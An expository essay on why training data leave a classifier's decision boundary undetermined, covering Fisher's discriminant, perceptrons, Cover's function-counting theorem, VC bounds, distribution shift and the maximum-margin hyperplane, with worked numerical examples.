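# Machine learning as high-dimensional classification: why the decision boundary is not unique, and what that means for reliability

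## How learning algorithms come down to a decision boundary

Classification is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as messages into spam and legitimate mail, or scans into healthy and diseased. In supervised machine learning, a program works out a rule for doing this from examples that people have already sorted. Most such programs treat each example as a point in a space of many dimensions. In effect, they produce a surface, called the decision boundary, that divides the space into regions, each assigned to a class.

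The examples rarely determine exactly where the decision boundary should run, because many boundaries classify them equally well but give different answers for inputs that nobody has labeled. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) write that most machine learning algorithms solve classification problems in a high-dimensional space, and that "there exists no unique solution for the problem" because some room remains between the classes. Both parts of this claim are roughly right but need qualifying. The part about classification is less obvious, because the algorithms look very different from one another.

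### Points, labels and hyperplanes

A standard teaching example is a table of 150 iris flowers that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, with 50 flowers from each of the species *Iris setosa*, *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica*. The table lists four measurements for each flower, the length and width of a sepal and of a petal, in centimetres. These four numbers, in a fixed order, are the flower's feature vector, a point in four-dimensional space. The flower's species is its label. Similarly, a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in 10,000-dimensional space, with one number for each pixel.

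Loog (2017) describes the general problem in *Supervised Classification*. There are N examples, each with a feature vector x of d numbers and a label y, which is +1 or −1 when there are two classes. A classifier is any function that assigns a label to every point of the space, including points where there is no example. The examples used to fit the classifier are the training data. Developers hold back other examples as test data to estimate how often the classifier errs on inputs not used to fit it. This estimate assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one source, the training distribution. Loog remarks that people seldom state this assumption.

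Someone who knew that distribution exactly would not need to learn anything from examples. They could pick the more probable class at each point, and no other rule would make fewer errors on average. This rule, called the Bayes classifier, is only a theoretical benchmark, because in practice we have only the N examples.

Most classifiers reach a label in two steps. A function f, the discriminant, gives the input a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the sign changes. The simplest discriminant is linear:

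f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a list of d weights, one for each feature; w·x is the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight; and b is a constant. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in general. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to the + side, while b shifts the hyperplane away from the origin. Doubling both w and b doubles every score but changes no label, so settings of w and b that differ only by a positive factor give the same classifier.

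Even with a single feature, different boundaries can fit the same data. In Fisher's table, the longest *setosa* petal is 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of either other species is 3.0 cm. The lecture notes *Classification* separate *setosa* from the rest with the rule "petal length below 2", and remark that more than one line is possible. A threshold of 2.9 cm separates the 150 flowers equally well. A new flower with a 2.5 cm petal would be *setosa* under the second rule but not the first, and the 150 flowers give no basis for choosing between them.

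### Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression

Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, wanted to use all four measurements at once. His question, which Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, quotes, was which weighted sum of the measurements makes the difference between the species' means largest in proportion to the standard deviation within species. Write m for the difference between the two mean vectors, and S for the within-species covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary together inside a class. The task is to maximise

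(w·m)² / (w·Sw)

and the solution is w = S⁻¹m, up to a constant factor. If all features vary equally and independently, S drops out and w points straight from one mean to the other. Otherwise the factor S⁻¹ reduces the weight of features that scatter widely within a species and corrects for features that largely repeat each other. In Mardia's calculation, one weighted sum of this type, extended to three species, misplaces only two of the 150 flowers.

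Fisher's criterion gives only a direction, so a classifier also needs a value for b. The usual choice puts the hyperplane through the midpoint between the two means. This choice is well justified if both classes follow normal distributions (the bell curve, in several dimensions) with the same covariance matrix and are equally common. The logarithm of the ratio of their probability densities is then linear in x, because the terms with squares of x are identical and cancel, and it equals zero on exactly this hyperplane. Fisher's classifier is therefore the Bayes classifier for such data. Real data may not meet these assumptions.

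Two years later, Fisher (1938) used regression to derive the same weights in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*. For samples of N₁ and N₂ objects, he assigned the value N₂/(N₁+N₂) to every object in the first sample and −N₁/(N₁+N₂) to every object in the second, then fitted an ordinary regression to predict this artificial value from the measurements. The regression coefficients are proportional to the discriminant's weights, so least squares, a method for predicting quantities, can also be used to draw a boundary.

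Logistic regression keeps the linear form and drops the assumption about how the features are distributed. It treats f(x) as the logarithm of the odds that the input belongs to the + class, so the probability of + is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). A score of 0 means a probability of one half, and a score of 2 means about 0.88. Fitting searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable. The boundary is again the hyperplane f(x) = 0.

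Both methods select from the same model class, the set of all linear discriminants, but they usually return different ones because they penalise examples differently. Loog writes each method as the minimisation of a loss that depends on y·f(x), which is positive for a correctly classified example and grows as the example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. The loss is (1 − y·f(x))² for least squares and log₂(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) for logistic regression. For an example well on the correct side, with y·f(x) = 3, the least-squares loss is 4 and the logistic loss is about 0.07. A cluster of easy, distant examples can therefore shift Fisher's hyperplane a good deal while hardly moving the logistic one.

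### Neighbours and trees

The nearest-neighbour rule has no weights. It gives a new point the label of the nearest training example, as *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) states. Its discriminant can be written as the distance to the nearest − example minus the distance to the nearest + example, and the sign gives the label. Each training example has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other example. The boundary consists of the cell walls that separate a + example from a − example. Each wall is flat, but together they can make a very irregular surface, as *Adaptive k-nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) notes. In the common extension, the k nearest examples vote on the label.

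The nearest-neighbour rule is crude, but as the sample grows without limit, its error rate is at most twice that of the Bayes classifier, as Cover (1982) notes in *This Week's Citation Classic*. For two classes, the sharper form of the bound is 2P(1 − P), where P is the Bayes error rate, so an unavoidable error of 5% becomes at most 9.5%. With a finite sample, the result depends on which examples the sample contains and on the measure of distance. Loog says Euclidean distance is the usual choice, but in principle any other would do.

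A decision tree is a sequence of tests, typically on one feature at a time. For example, a tree might test whether a flower's petal is shorter than 2.5 cm and, if not, whether it is narrower than 1.7 cm. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds a class. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) explains that each leaf is a region of feature space, and that the tree's output is constant across the region and jumps at its edge. When each test uses a single feature, the boundary consists of pieces parallel to the axes. *Geometric Decision Tree* (2010) contrasts this with oblique trees, which test a weighted sum of features at each step and so produce slanted pieces. Given enough tests, a tree can match very complicated labellings of the training data.

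Loog treats nearest neighbours and decision trees separately from the other methods because they do not really fit the scheme of choosing a set of functions and a loss, then minimising that loss. They still produce a decision boundary, so describing learning as finding a boundary covers more methods than describing it as minimising a loss.

Mardia compared several of these methods on the iris data, using only sepal length and width, on which the species overlap. He applied Fisher's rule, a maximum-likelihood rule that assumes normal classes with equal covariances, a classification tree, and a kernel classifier, which estimates each class's density near a point. On the 150 flowers used for training, Fisher's rule classified 117 correctly, the maximum-likelihood rule 120, the tree 119 and the kernel classifier 127. These totals support Mardia's conclusion that the methods are very similar,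 but the labels for individual flowers differ more. Fisher's rule and the tree differ by only two in the number of flowers they classify correctly, but they give different labels to 18 flowers, or 12% of the data. Even the closest pair he reports, the tree and the maximum-likelihood rule, disagree on nine.

### Neural networks

A neural network connects many simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. One popular choice, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. A single unit can only produce a linear classifier, as the perceptron of 1958 did. A network needs at least two layers to produce a curved or broken boundary.

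For example, suppose there is one feature x, and the + class lies where x is above 1 or below −1, with the − class in between. No single threshold separates the two classes, but we can add two units that compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The input 2 then becomes the point (2, 0), −2 becomes (0, 2), and 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0). In this new space the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates the classes, so the final unit needs only the linear discriminant f = h₁ + h₂ − 1. In terms of x, this line is a boundary made of two points, −1 and 1.

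The usual deep classifiers also end in a linear classifier, and the earlier layers compute its feature vector. Unlike in Fisher's setting, training adjusts these features together with the final weights. As a result, Loog argues, one can't normally expect to find the best fit, whereas there is a reasonable hope of doing so with a linear model and a convex loss (one with no separate local valleys). A full definition of the classifier must therefore include the exact optimisation procedure as well as the model class and the loss. Two training runs on the same data may end with different boundaries if they start from different weights.

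### Language models choose among tokens

With more than two classes, the classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the largest score. If the scores are linear, with weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ for class i, then classes i and j tie on the hyperplane (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0, and the boundary between them lies on this hyperplane.

A language model is a classifier of this kind, with one class for each token in a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. Its developers train it to predict each token in a text from the ones before it, the context. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, explicitly describe this as classification of contexts. The body of the network turns the context into a vector h, and a matrix with one row per token turns h into one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores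 into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Together, the matrix and softmax are a multi-class logistic regression on learned features. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) writes the choice of the most probable token in the form above, as the token c with the largest value of w_c·h + b_c.

A language model's training data needs no manual labelling, because the label of a context is the next token in the text. The classes normally overlap, because different tokens can follow the same context. Zucchet and colleagues point out that "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable after "the cat sat on the". *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) groups all occurrences of a context and gives it a soft label, the proportion of times that each token followed. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) counts in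 the same way. Suppose a context occurs ten times in the training text, six times before "mat" and four times before "floor". A rule that returns one token per context must get at least four of the ten wrong, however large the network.

### Where the reduction is loose

Regression does not fit this description well. Its output is a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, so a prediction is off by some amount rather than simply right or wrong. Fisher's paper of 1938 shows that regression and classification can share the same arithmetic, but regression has no decision boundary until someone adds a threshold. For example, a rule that brakes a vehicle when the predicted distance falls below 50 metres creates a boundary, and an error of one metre then matters near 50 metres and almost nowhere else. Regression solutions are not unique either, since many curves pass through the same data points.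 But where the curves differ slightly between those points, their predictions also differ only slightly, which need not change any decision.

Whole texts are a harder case. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If every possible text were a class, 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give about 10⁹⁴ classes, almost none of which appear in any training set. Programs that generate text often draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same context can lead to different tokens. The whole distribution then matters, and the highest score alone gives little information about it. Getting the distribution right is also harder than getting the top token right. In the simplified model of Zucchet and colleagues, the number of contexts that a final layer of fixed size can store falls in proportion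 to k, the number of equally likely continuations. Even a sequence of individually plausible tokens may form a false or useless answer. Reward models give one score to a finished answer, which restores something like a discriminant at that level.

Classification fits most loosely for agents, systems that take a series of actions, such as steering a car or running commands on a computer. Each choice from a fixed list of actions has the form of a classification, but the action changes what the agent meets next, so Loog's assumption of independent draws from one distribution fails. For example, a steering model may be trained on recordings of careful drivers, which contain few views from the edge of the road. One slightly wrong turn brings the car closer to the edge, where the images look less like the training data and further mistakes become more likely. An error rate on recorded images does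 not measure this effect. A language model that reads its own earlier output as context has a milder version of the same problem.

### An example with two training points

A simple example with two features shows that the decision boundary is not unique. The boundaries in this example all pass through the origin, so b = 0. The training data are the point (2, 1), labelled +, and the point (−2, −1), labelled −. A weight vector w = (w₁, w₂) classifies the + example correctly if 2w₁ + w₂ > 0, and the − example correctly if −2w₁ − w₂ < 0, which is the same condition. Every w that meets this condition is a separator, meaning that it classifies both examples correctly. There are infinitely many separators, and they point in every direction within a half-plane.

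The weights (2, 1) give a new input at (1, −1.5) a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so its label is +. The weights (1, 1) give it 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so its label is −. Yet both classifiers label all the training data correctly. We call a new input ambiguous if two such separators disagree on its label. (Zucchet and colleagues use "ambiguous" differently, for a context with several plausible next tokens.) In this example, every input off the straight line through the two training points is ambiguous, because the boundary can tilt far enough to put the input on either side and still separate the two training points.

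Changing the algorithm does not remove the problem. The nearest-neighbour rule labels the new input +, since its squared distance is 7.25 to the + example and 9.25 to the − example. But if the features are lengths in centimetres and someone records the second one in millimetres, the new input becomes (1, −15) and the examples become (2, 10) and (−2, −10). The − example is then much nearer, so the label changes to −. A decision tree with a single test can fit both examples by checking whether the first feature is above 0 or whether the second is. The first test labels the new input + and the second labels it −. Fisher's rule gives no answer, because it uses the spread within each class and a single example has none.

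Training data are separable if some boundary in the model class divides them without error. Infinitely many boundaries then do so, and the data don't determine which one to use. When the data overlap, different boundaries can still tie on the number of errors, and only an added choice of loss function and model class gives a unique answer. The popular claim often confuses the two cases. Braband and Schäbe argue from the gap between the classes, which is the separable case, but then work through an example in which a threshold divides two overlapping normal distributions. That example has no gap, so every threshold makes both kinds of error. The best threshold can be calculated from the distributions, how common each class is and how serious each kind of error is.

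## Perceptrons and the count of possible separators, 1958–1989

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, proposed a model of how a brain might store information and use it to recognise things. Its best-known descendant is a short rule that finds a hyperplane separating two classes whenever one exists. Which hyperplane it finds depends on incidental details, such as the order of the examples. Mathematicians soon worked out how many labellings of a data set a hyperplane can separate, how often the separators disagree about a new input, and when that disagreement must be small.

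### The perceptron rule and its mistake bound

In its standard modern form, the perceptron rule starts with the weight vector w = 0 and takes the training examples one at a time. If y(w·x) is positive, w gives the correct label and stays unchanged. Otherwise the rule replaces w with w + yx. This raises y(w·x) by x·x, the squared length of x, so the score of that example moves towards the correct side. The rule cycles through the examples until it completes a full pass without a mistake.

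The rule needs no separate step for the constant b. If every input has an extra feature that always equals 1, the weight of that feature serves as b. Every hyperplane in d dimensions therefore corresponds to a hyperplane through the origin in d + 1 dimensions, so it is enough to study hyperplanes through the origin.

Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1962) bounded the number of mistakes the perceptron rule makes in training. Suppose that no training input is longer than R, and that for some weight vector u of length 1 and some γ > 0, every example satisfies y(u·x) ≥ γ. Then the rule makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many examples there are.

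The proof bounds w·u and the length of w as mistakes accumulate. Each mistake adds yx to w, which raises w·u by at least γ, so after k mistakes w·u is at least kγ. The same update changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + x·x. The first term is zero or negative because the rule updates only after a mistake, so the squared length grows by at most R² per mistake. After k mistakes, the length of w is therefore at most R√k. Since u has length 1, w·u cannot exceed the length of w. Hence kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

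If no separator exists, the rule never gets through all the examples without a mistake, so it runs forever. *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, compares the rule with storing every example in memory. Storage works for any data set but needs room for all of it, while the perceptron keeps only its weights and works perfectly only on linearly separable data.

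Novikoff's bound holds for every order of the examples, but the final w can depend on the order. Suppose the training data are (3, 1), labelled +, and (−1, −3), labelled −. Then R² = 10, and the best u points along (1, 1) and gives γ² = 8. The bound is R²/γ² = 1.25, so the rule makes at most one mistake. If the + example comes first, the rule changes w from 0 to (3, 1), which also classifies the − example correctly, so training stops. If the − example comes first, training stops at w = (1, 3). The order therefore determines the label of a new input at (1, −1), which scores 2 with the first weights and −2 with the second.

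### The cone of separators

Each training example imposes one condition on the weights, y(w·x) > 0. In the example above, the conditions are 3w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₁ + 3w₂ > 0. If two weight vectors meet all the conditions, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the separators form a convex cone. Here the cone is a wedge of about 127 degrees, running from the direction (3, −1) round to (−1, 3).

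The cone is also open, so a small enough change to a separator leaves it a separator. In Novikoff's terms, if v differs from u by a vector shorter than γ/R, then v·x differs from u·x by less than γ for every training input, so no label changes. In two or more dimensions, the existence of one separator therefore implies infinitely many, differing in direction as well as length. A larger ratio R/γ allows more mistakes in training and guarantees less room around u.

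We can picture all the labellings of a data set at once by plotting weight vectors instead of inputs. Each training input x then corresponds to a hyperplane, the set of w with w·x = 0, and crossing it changes only the label of x. These hyperplanes cut the space of weights into cones, each containing all the separators of one labelling. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the problem of counting such cones back to Jakob Steiner, who solved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended the answer to any number of dimensions. They also show that the average cone takes up a fraction of the space equal to one divided by the number of cones. Two training inputs in the plane give four cones, so the average is a quarter. The 127-degree wedge takes up 35%, and the cones of the two labellings that give both inputs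 the same label take up 15% each.

### Cover's count

Thomas Cover, an engineer at Stanford, applied this geometry to learning machines. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n points with + and −. Let C(n, d) be the number of these labellings for which some hyperplane through the origin in d dimensions separates the + points from the − points. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that every d of them are linearly independent. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution meet this condition with probability 1.

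Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first n points. If one of its separators passes exactly through the new point, we can tilt that separator slightly either way, so the new point can have either label. If none does, the new point always falls on the same side, and only one label is possible. The number of labellings for n + 1 points is thus C(n, d) plus the number of old labellings that have a separator through the new point. Forcing w to be perpendicular to one given point removes one dimension, so this extra number is C(n, d − 1). Therefore

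C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

A single point can have either label, so C(1, d) = 2 for any d of at least 1, and in zero dimensions the count is 0. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

C(n, d) = 2 Σ binom(n − 1, k), summed from k = 0 to d − 1

where binom(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of n − 1. For three points in the plane, the result is 2(1 + 2) = 6, so hyperplanes separate six of the eight labellings. For n points in the plane it is 2n, the number of sectors into which n lines through the origin divide it.

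When n is no greater than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(n, d) = 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. When n is greater than d, the fraction C(n, d)/2ⁿ equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With d = 100 and n = 150, the expected number of heads is 74.5 and the probability of more than 99 is about 2 in 100,000, so all but that fraction of labellings are separable. At n = 200 the fraction of separable labellings is exactly one half, because 99 or fewer heads in 199 tosses is as likely as 100 or more. At n = 250 it drops to about 0.07%, or 0.08% by the normal approximation that Orhan gives.

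The drop becomes steeper as d grows, and in the limit the fraction plotted against n/d becomes a step at 2 (*Machine learning with neural networks*, 2019). According to *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016), if the number of points stays below 2d by a fixed percentage, the chance that a random labelling is not separable shrinks exponentially with d. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, accordingly gives 2d as the natural capacity of a family of surfaces with d adjustable parameters, which agrees with earlier experiments by J. Koford and R. Brown at Stanford.

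The count applies to curved surfaces as well as hyperplanes if the score is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. For example, a quadratic surface in 100 features has 5,151 coefficients, one for each feature, each square, each product of two different features and the constant. Its capacity is therefore about 10,300 random labels, compared with 202 for a hyperplane with a constant. Neural networks also adjust the functions, so the count does not directly apply to them, but experiments have shown that large networks can fit random labels too.

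Separating the training data may therefore be no achievement. Suppose a hospital has 150 scans, summarises each with 100 numbers, and finds a hyperplane that separates the healthy patients from the sick without error. If the points are in general position, some hyperplane would almost certainly separate them just as well had the diagnoses been replaced by coin tosses. The fit is almost no evidence that the 100 numbers are related to the disease.

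Real data often break the assumption of general position, because the features repeat or constrain one another. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to such data. Let r be the number of dimensions that the points span, and let s be the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s is positive and smaller than r, the number of separable labellings lies strictly between C(n, s) and C(n, r). For example, take four points in general position except that the fourth is the sum of the first two, so that they span three dimensions. If the first two share a label, the fourth must share it too. This leaves 12 separable labellings, compared with 14 for four points in general position in three dimensions. If the points are in general position within a smaller subspace, s and r are equal, and that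 number replaces d in the formula. A linear classifier would therefore have a capacity of 40 on scans that are described by 100 numbers but vary in only 20 dimensions, and it could almost never separate 150 of them with random labels.

### How often a new input is ambiguous

The same derivation answers a question closer to the concerns of anyone who uses a classifier: how often do the training data leave the label of a new input open? A new input is ambiguous exactly when some separator of the training data passes through it, since that separator can tilt either way. C(n, d − 1) of the C(n, d) separable labellings have such a separator. If we pick a separable labelling at random, the new input is therefore ambiguous with probability

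C(n, d − 1) / C(n, d)

Cover's earlier report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), derives this result for hyperplanes with a constant b. These hyperplanes have one more adjustable weight, so the ratio is C(n, d)/C(n, d + 1).

For large d, the probability tends to 1 if n/d is below 2, and to 1/(n/d − 1) if n/d is above 2. The limit depends on the last term of the sum for C(n, d), the only term missing from the sum for C(n, d − 1). When n is below 2d, the largest terms come earlier, near k = n/2, so dropping the last one makes almost no difference. When n is above 2d, the terms are still growing at the end of the sum, each about n/d − 1 times the one before. Adding them as a geometric series shows that the terms before the last make up a fraction 1/(n/d − 1) of the total.

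For d = 100, the exact formulas give the following values.

| Training examples | Random labellings that are separable | Chance that a new input is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.998% | 99.998% |
| 200 | 50% | 89% |
| 250 | 0.07% | 64% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |

The ambiguity declines much more slowly than the chance of separability. At 250 examples, hardly any random labelling is separable, but when one is, nearly two thirds of new inputs could still receive either label. Cover concluded that, for random labels, the common belief that a large number of examples settles the response to a new pattern is misleading.

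Real labels are not random, and Cover explicitly left out what he called "bunching according to category". With fewer than d examples, this omission makes no difference, because the examples and the new input together make at most d points. If those points are in general position, every labelling of them is separable, so the new input is ambiguous whatever the training labels are.

With more examples, the share of ambiguous inputs depends on the labels. Cover and Efron's geometry gives an exact test for whether an input is ambiguous. Each training input is multiplied by its label, and the test uses the set of all sums of the resulting vectors with non-negative coefficients. Every separator labels the nonzero inputs in this set + and their opposites −. All other nonzero inputs are ambiguous. For the two examples (3, 1) and (−1, −3), labelled + and −, the set is the 53-degree wedge between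 (3, 1) and (1, 3). This wedge and its opposite leave 70% of all directions ambiguous. If both examples were labelled +, only 30% would be ambiguous. The average over the four possible labellings is 50%, the value of C(2, 1)/C(2, 2), but each labelling is about 20 percentage points above or below it.

When each class forms a tight cluster on its own side of the origin, the labelled vectors all point in similar directions, so the set is narrow and most of the space is ambiguous. But ordinary new inputs come from the same clusters, and with enough examples many of them may fall inside the set. Cover's ratio can then be too high as an estimate of ambiguity for ordinary inputs and too low for inputs from elsewhere.

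### Cutting off a single point

Cover's limit of about 2d points applies to labellings chosen at random. Some labellings are far easier to separate, such as those that set one point against all the rest. In 2009, David Donoho and Jared Tanner showed that, in high dimensions, a hyperplane can usually separate a random point from a very large random set if the points follow a normal distribution. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018), Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues proved similar results, known as stochastic separation theorems, for much wider classes of distributions. They also showed that Fisher's discriminant is often enough to separate the point, without searching for a better hyperplane.

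Suppose we draw points uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin in d dimensions, and try to separate one point x from the rest with a hyperplane perpendicular to the line from the origin to x, placed just short of x. Another point y falls on the same side as x only if x·y ≥ x·x. For a given y, the points x that satisfy this fill a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to y. Its radius is at most one half, so it takes up at most 2⁻ᵈ of the large ball's volume. In 100 dimensions that is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A trillion points form about 10²⁴ ordered pairs, and the chance that any pair fails is still below one in a million. In three dimensions the same bound is one eighth for each pair, which is why the result seems so surprising to us.

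Gorban and colleagues want to use this to repair AI systems. When a system makes an error, a small external classifier, which they call a corrector, learns to recognise that situation and replaces the output, leaving the original system unchanged. They report that in earlier work such a corrector removed spurious errors from a neural network that detected pedestrians, with almost no loss of its existing skills.

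Adding a corrector to a classifier can change its label for one chosen input while leaving its labels for a trillion others unchanged. If the model class allows such additions, agreement on a very large set of recorded cases does not determine the label of the next case.

The theorems need data spread over many dimensions. In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) point out that dense clusters (small regions with unexpectedly high probability) violate the usual assumptions, and they prove new theorems for data with many clusters. A corrector that recognises one image in a tight cluster may also change the labels of its neighbours, which helps only if the original system was wrong about them too.

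### How far two separators disagree

The share of ambiguous inputs can be much larger than the disagreement between any particular pair of separators. For two hyperplanes through the origin, this disagreement has a simple formula. Let θ be the angle between their weight vectors w and v. Both labels depend only on the part of the input that lies in the plane containing w and v, so we can ignore all other directions. In that plane the two boundaries are lines that cross at the origin, and the labels differ in two opposite wedges of angle θ each. If all directions of the input are equally likely, the fraction on which the hyperplanes disagree is 2θ/2π, or

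θ/π

The weights (2, 1) and (1, 1), which both separated the two training points in the earlier example, are 18.4 degrees apart and classify about 10% of directions differently. The weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), which the perceptron rule reaches from the same data in different orders, are 53 degrees apart and classify about 30% differently. In high dimensions, two weight vectors chosen independently at random are nearly perpendicular, so they classify about half of directions differently.

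Real inputs do not come equally from all directions. If both training points in the perceptron example stand for tight clusters, and every new input falls inside a cluster, then (3, 1) and (1, 3) never disagree. How much harm the choice between two separators can do depends on where new inputs come from as well as on the angle between the separators.

### A bound for every separator, on one distribution

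If new inputs come from the training distribution, enough training examples make it likely that every separator that fits them is also accurate on the new inputs. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis Dimension*, prove this for any model class in which the number of possible labellings grows slowly enough with the number of points. They measure the size of the class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. By Cover's count, this number is d for hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions.

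The proof uses an idea of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Suppose that some separator of the n training examples has an error rate above ε on the training distribution. Imagine drawing n more examples from the same source. Unless n is very small, the bad separator will probably make at least εn/2 errors on them, although it made none on the first n. Now pool the 2n examples and split them at random into two halves. For any one labelling with that many errors, the chance that all the errors land in the second half is at most 2^(−εn/2). Hyperplanes can produce at most C(2n, d) labellings of the pool, so the chance that any bad separator exists is at most

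2 · C(2n, d) · 2^(−εn/2)

For fixed d, the count grows only like a power of n, while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so their product eventually approaches zero. With d = 100, ε = 5% and 50,000 examples, the count is about 2¹¹²⁷ and the last factor is 2⁻¹²⁵⁰, so the chance of a bad separator is at most about 2⁻¹²². With 20,000 examples, the formula gives a number far above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The published theorem uses simpler but looser constants and requires about 128,000 examples in this case.

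The guarantee covers every separator, whichever algorithm found it, so it also limits how often two separators can disagree. When they disagree on an input, one of them must be wrong, so if each has an error rate of at most 5%, they can disagree on at most 10% of inputs from the training distribution. If all inputs come from that distribution and there are far more training examples than dimensions, it matters little that the boundary is not unique.

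These conclusions require independently drawn examples, a hyperplane that classifies the whole distribution correctly, and a model class that developers fix before they look at the data. Above all, new inputs must come from the same source as the training data.

### Why the bound fails elsewhere

Suppose there is a direction u that is perpendicular to every training input, so that u·x = 0 for all of them. Take any separator w and add a multiple of u. For each training input,

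(w + tu)·x = w·x + t(u·x) = w·x

Replacing w with w + tu changes neither the labels nor the scores of the training data, so any loss function computed from these scores has the same value for both. But a new input z with u·z ≠ 0 has the score w·z + t(u·z), which we can make any number, positive or negative, by choosing t.

Such a direction always exists if there are fewer examples than dimensions. It can also exist with any number of examples if they all lie in a smaller subspace. Häberle and Bölcskei use the same decomposition in their proof, where they discard the part of w perpendicular to the training inputs because it doesn't affect which labellings of those inputs are separable, and so doesn't change the count. The discarded part can still determine the predicted label of an input outside the subspace.

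Suppose that in a training set of 100 by 100 pixel photographs, the top left pixel is always black, with the value 0, because the camera's housing covers it. The pixel's weight then has no effect on how any training image is classified, and a million more images from the same camera would not change that. If a replacement camera leaves the pixel uncovered, its weight starts to affect the classification, but the training data does not determine what that weight should be.

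Therefore, no useful error bound can hold for every separator on such changed inputs. As t grows, the label that w + tu gives to z tends to the sign of u·z, and the label that w − tu gives tends to the opposite sign. If u·z is almost never zero, the two separators eventually disagree on almost every changed input. At most one can be right each time, so at least one has an error rate of about one half or more. Yet both separators have the same error rate as w on the training distribution if it lies in the subspace. Even a moderate t can cause substantial disagreement. If w is perpendicular to u and has the same length as tu, the two separators are at right angles and disagree on half of all directions. If tu is ten times as long as w, they disagree on 94%.

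The bound does not carry over to the changed inputs, even when the training inputs span the whole space. The cone of separators is open, so it contains two weight vectors that point in different directions, and some input z lies between their boundaries. If the changed inputs all fall close enough to z, the two separators disagree on every one of them, so whichever label is correct near z, one separator is wrong on all of them. This is consistent with the 1989 bound, because inputs near z may be very rare in the training distribution.

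The perceptron rule gives unused directions zero weight if it starts at w = 0. Every update adds or subtracts a training input, so the final w is a combination of training inputs and has no component along u. In the camera example, the weight of the covered pixel stays at 0. But if the rule starts from random weights, that pixel keeps its random starting weight because no update changes it. Two runs on the same million images may then classify every training image correctly and still disagree when the new camera is installed.

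## Rules for choosing one boundary, with and without overlap, 1963–2020

The perceptron rule stops at the first separator it reaches, so the result can depend on the order of the examples. In the 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues removed this dependence with a rule that picks the separator farthest from the training data. Other rules, such as logistic regression, can return a single boundary when the classes overlap. Each rule adds its own criterion to the training data, and a different criterion can give a different boundary.

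### The maximum-margin hyperplane

The distance from an input x to the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The margin of a separator is the smallest of these distances over the training examples. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the hyperplane, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest example scores +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the separator with the largest margin solves this problem:

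minimise ½ w·w, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, call the solution the optimal hyperplane. It exists whenever the training data are linearly separable, and it is unique. Suppose two different weight vectors, each with its own b, both had the shortest possible length. The average of the two solutions would also meet every condition, because the conditions are linear. But the average of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than either, so neither was the shortest, and there can be only one w.

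There is also only one b. At the solution, at least one + example scores exactly 1 and at least one − example scores exactly −1. Otherwise we could shift b until every + example scored above 1 and every − example scored below −1, and then shorten w.

For the iris flowers, the rule puts the petal-length threshold halfway between 1.9 cm and 3.0 cm, at 2.45 cm. For the two perceptron examples, (3, 1) labelled + and (−1, −3) labelled −, it gives weights in the direction (1, 1) regardless of the order of the examples. The perceptron labelled the input (1, −1) differently in each order, but under this rule the input lies exactly on the boundary.

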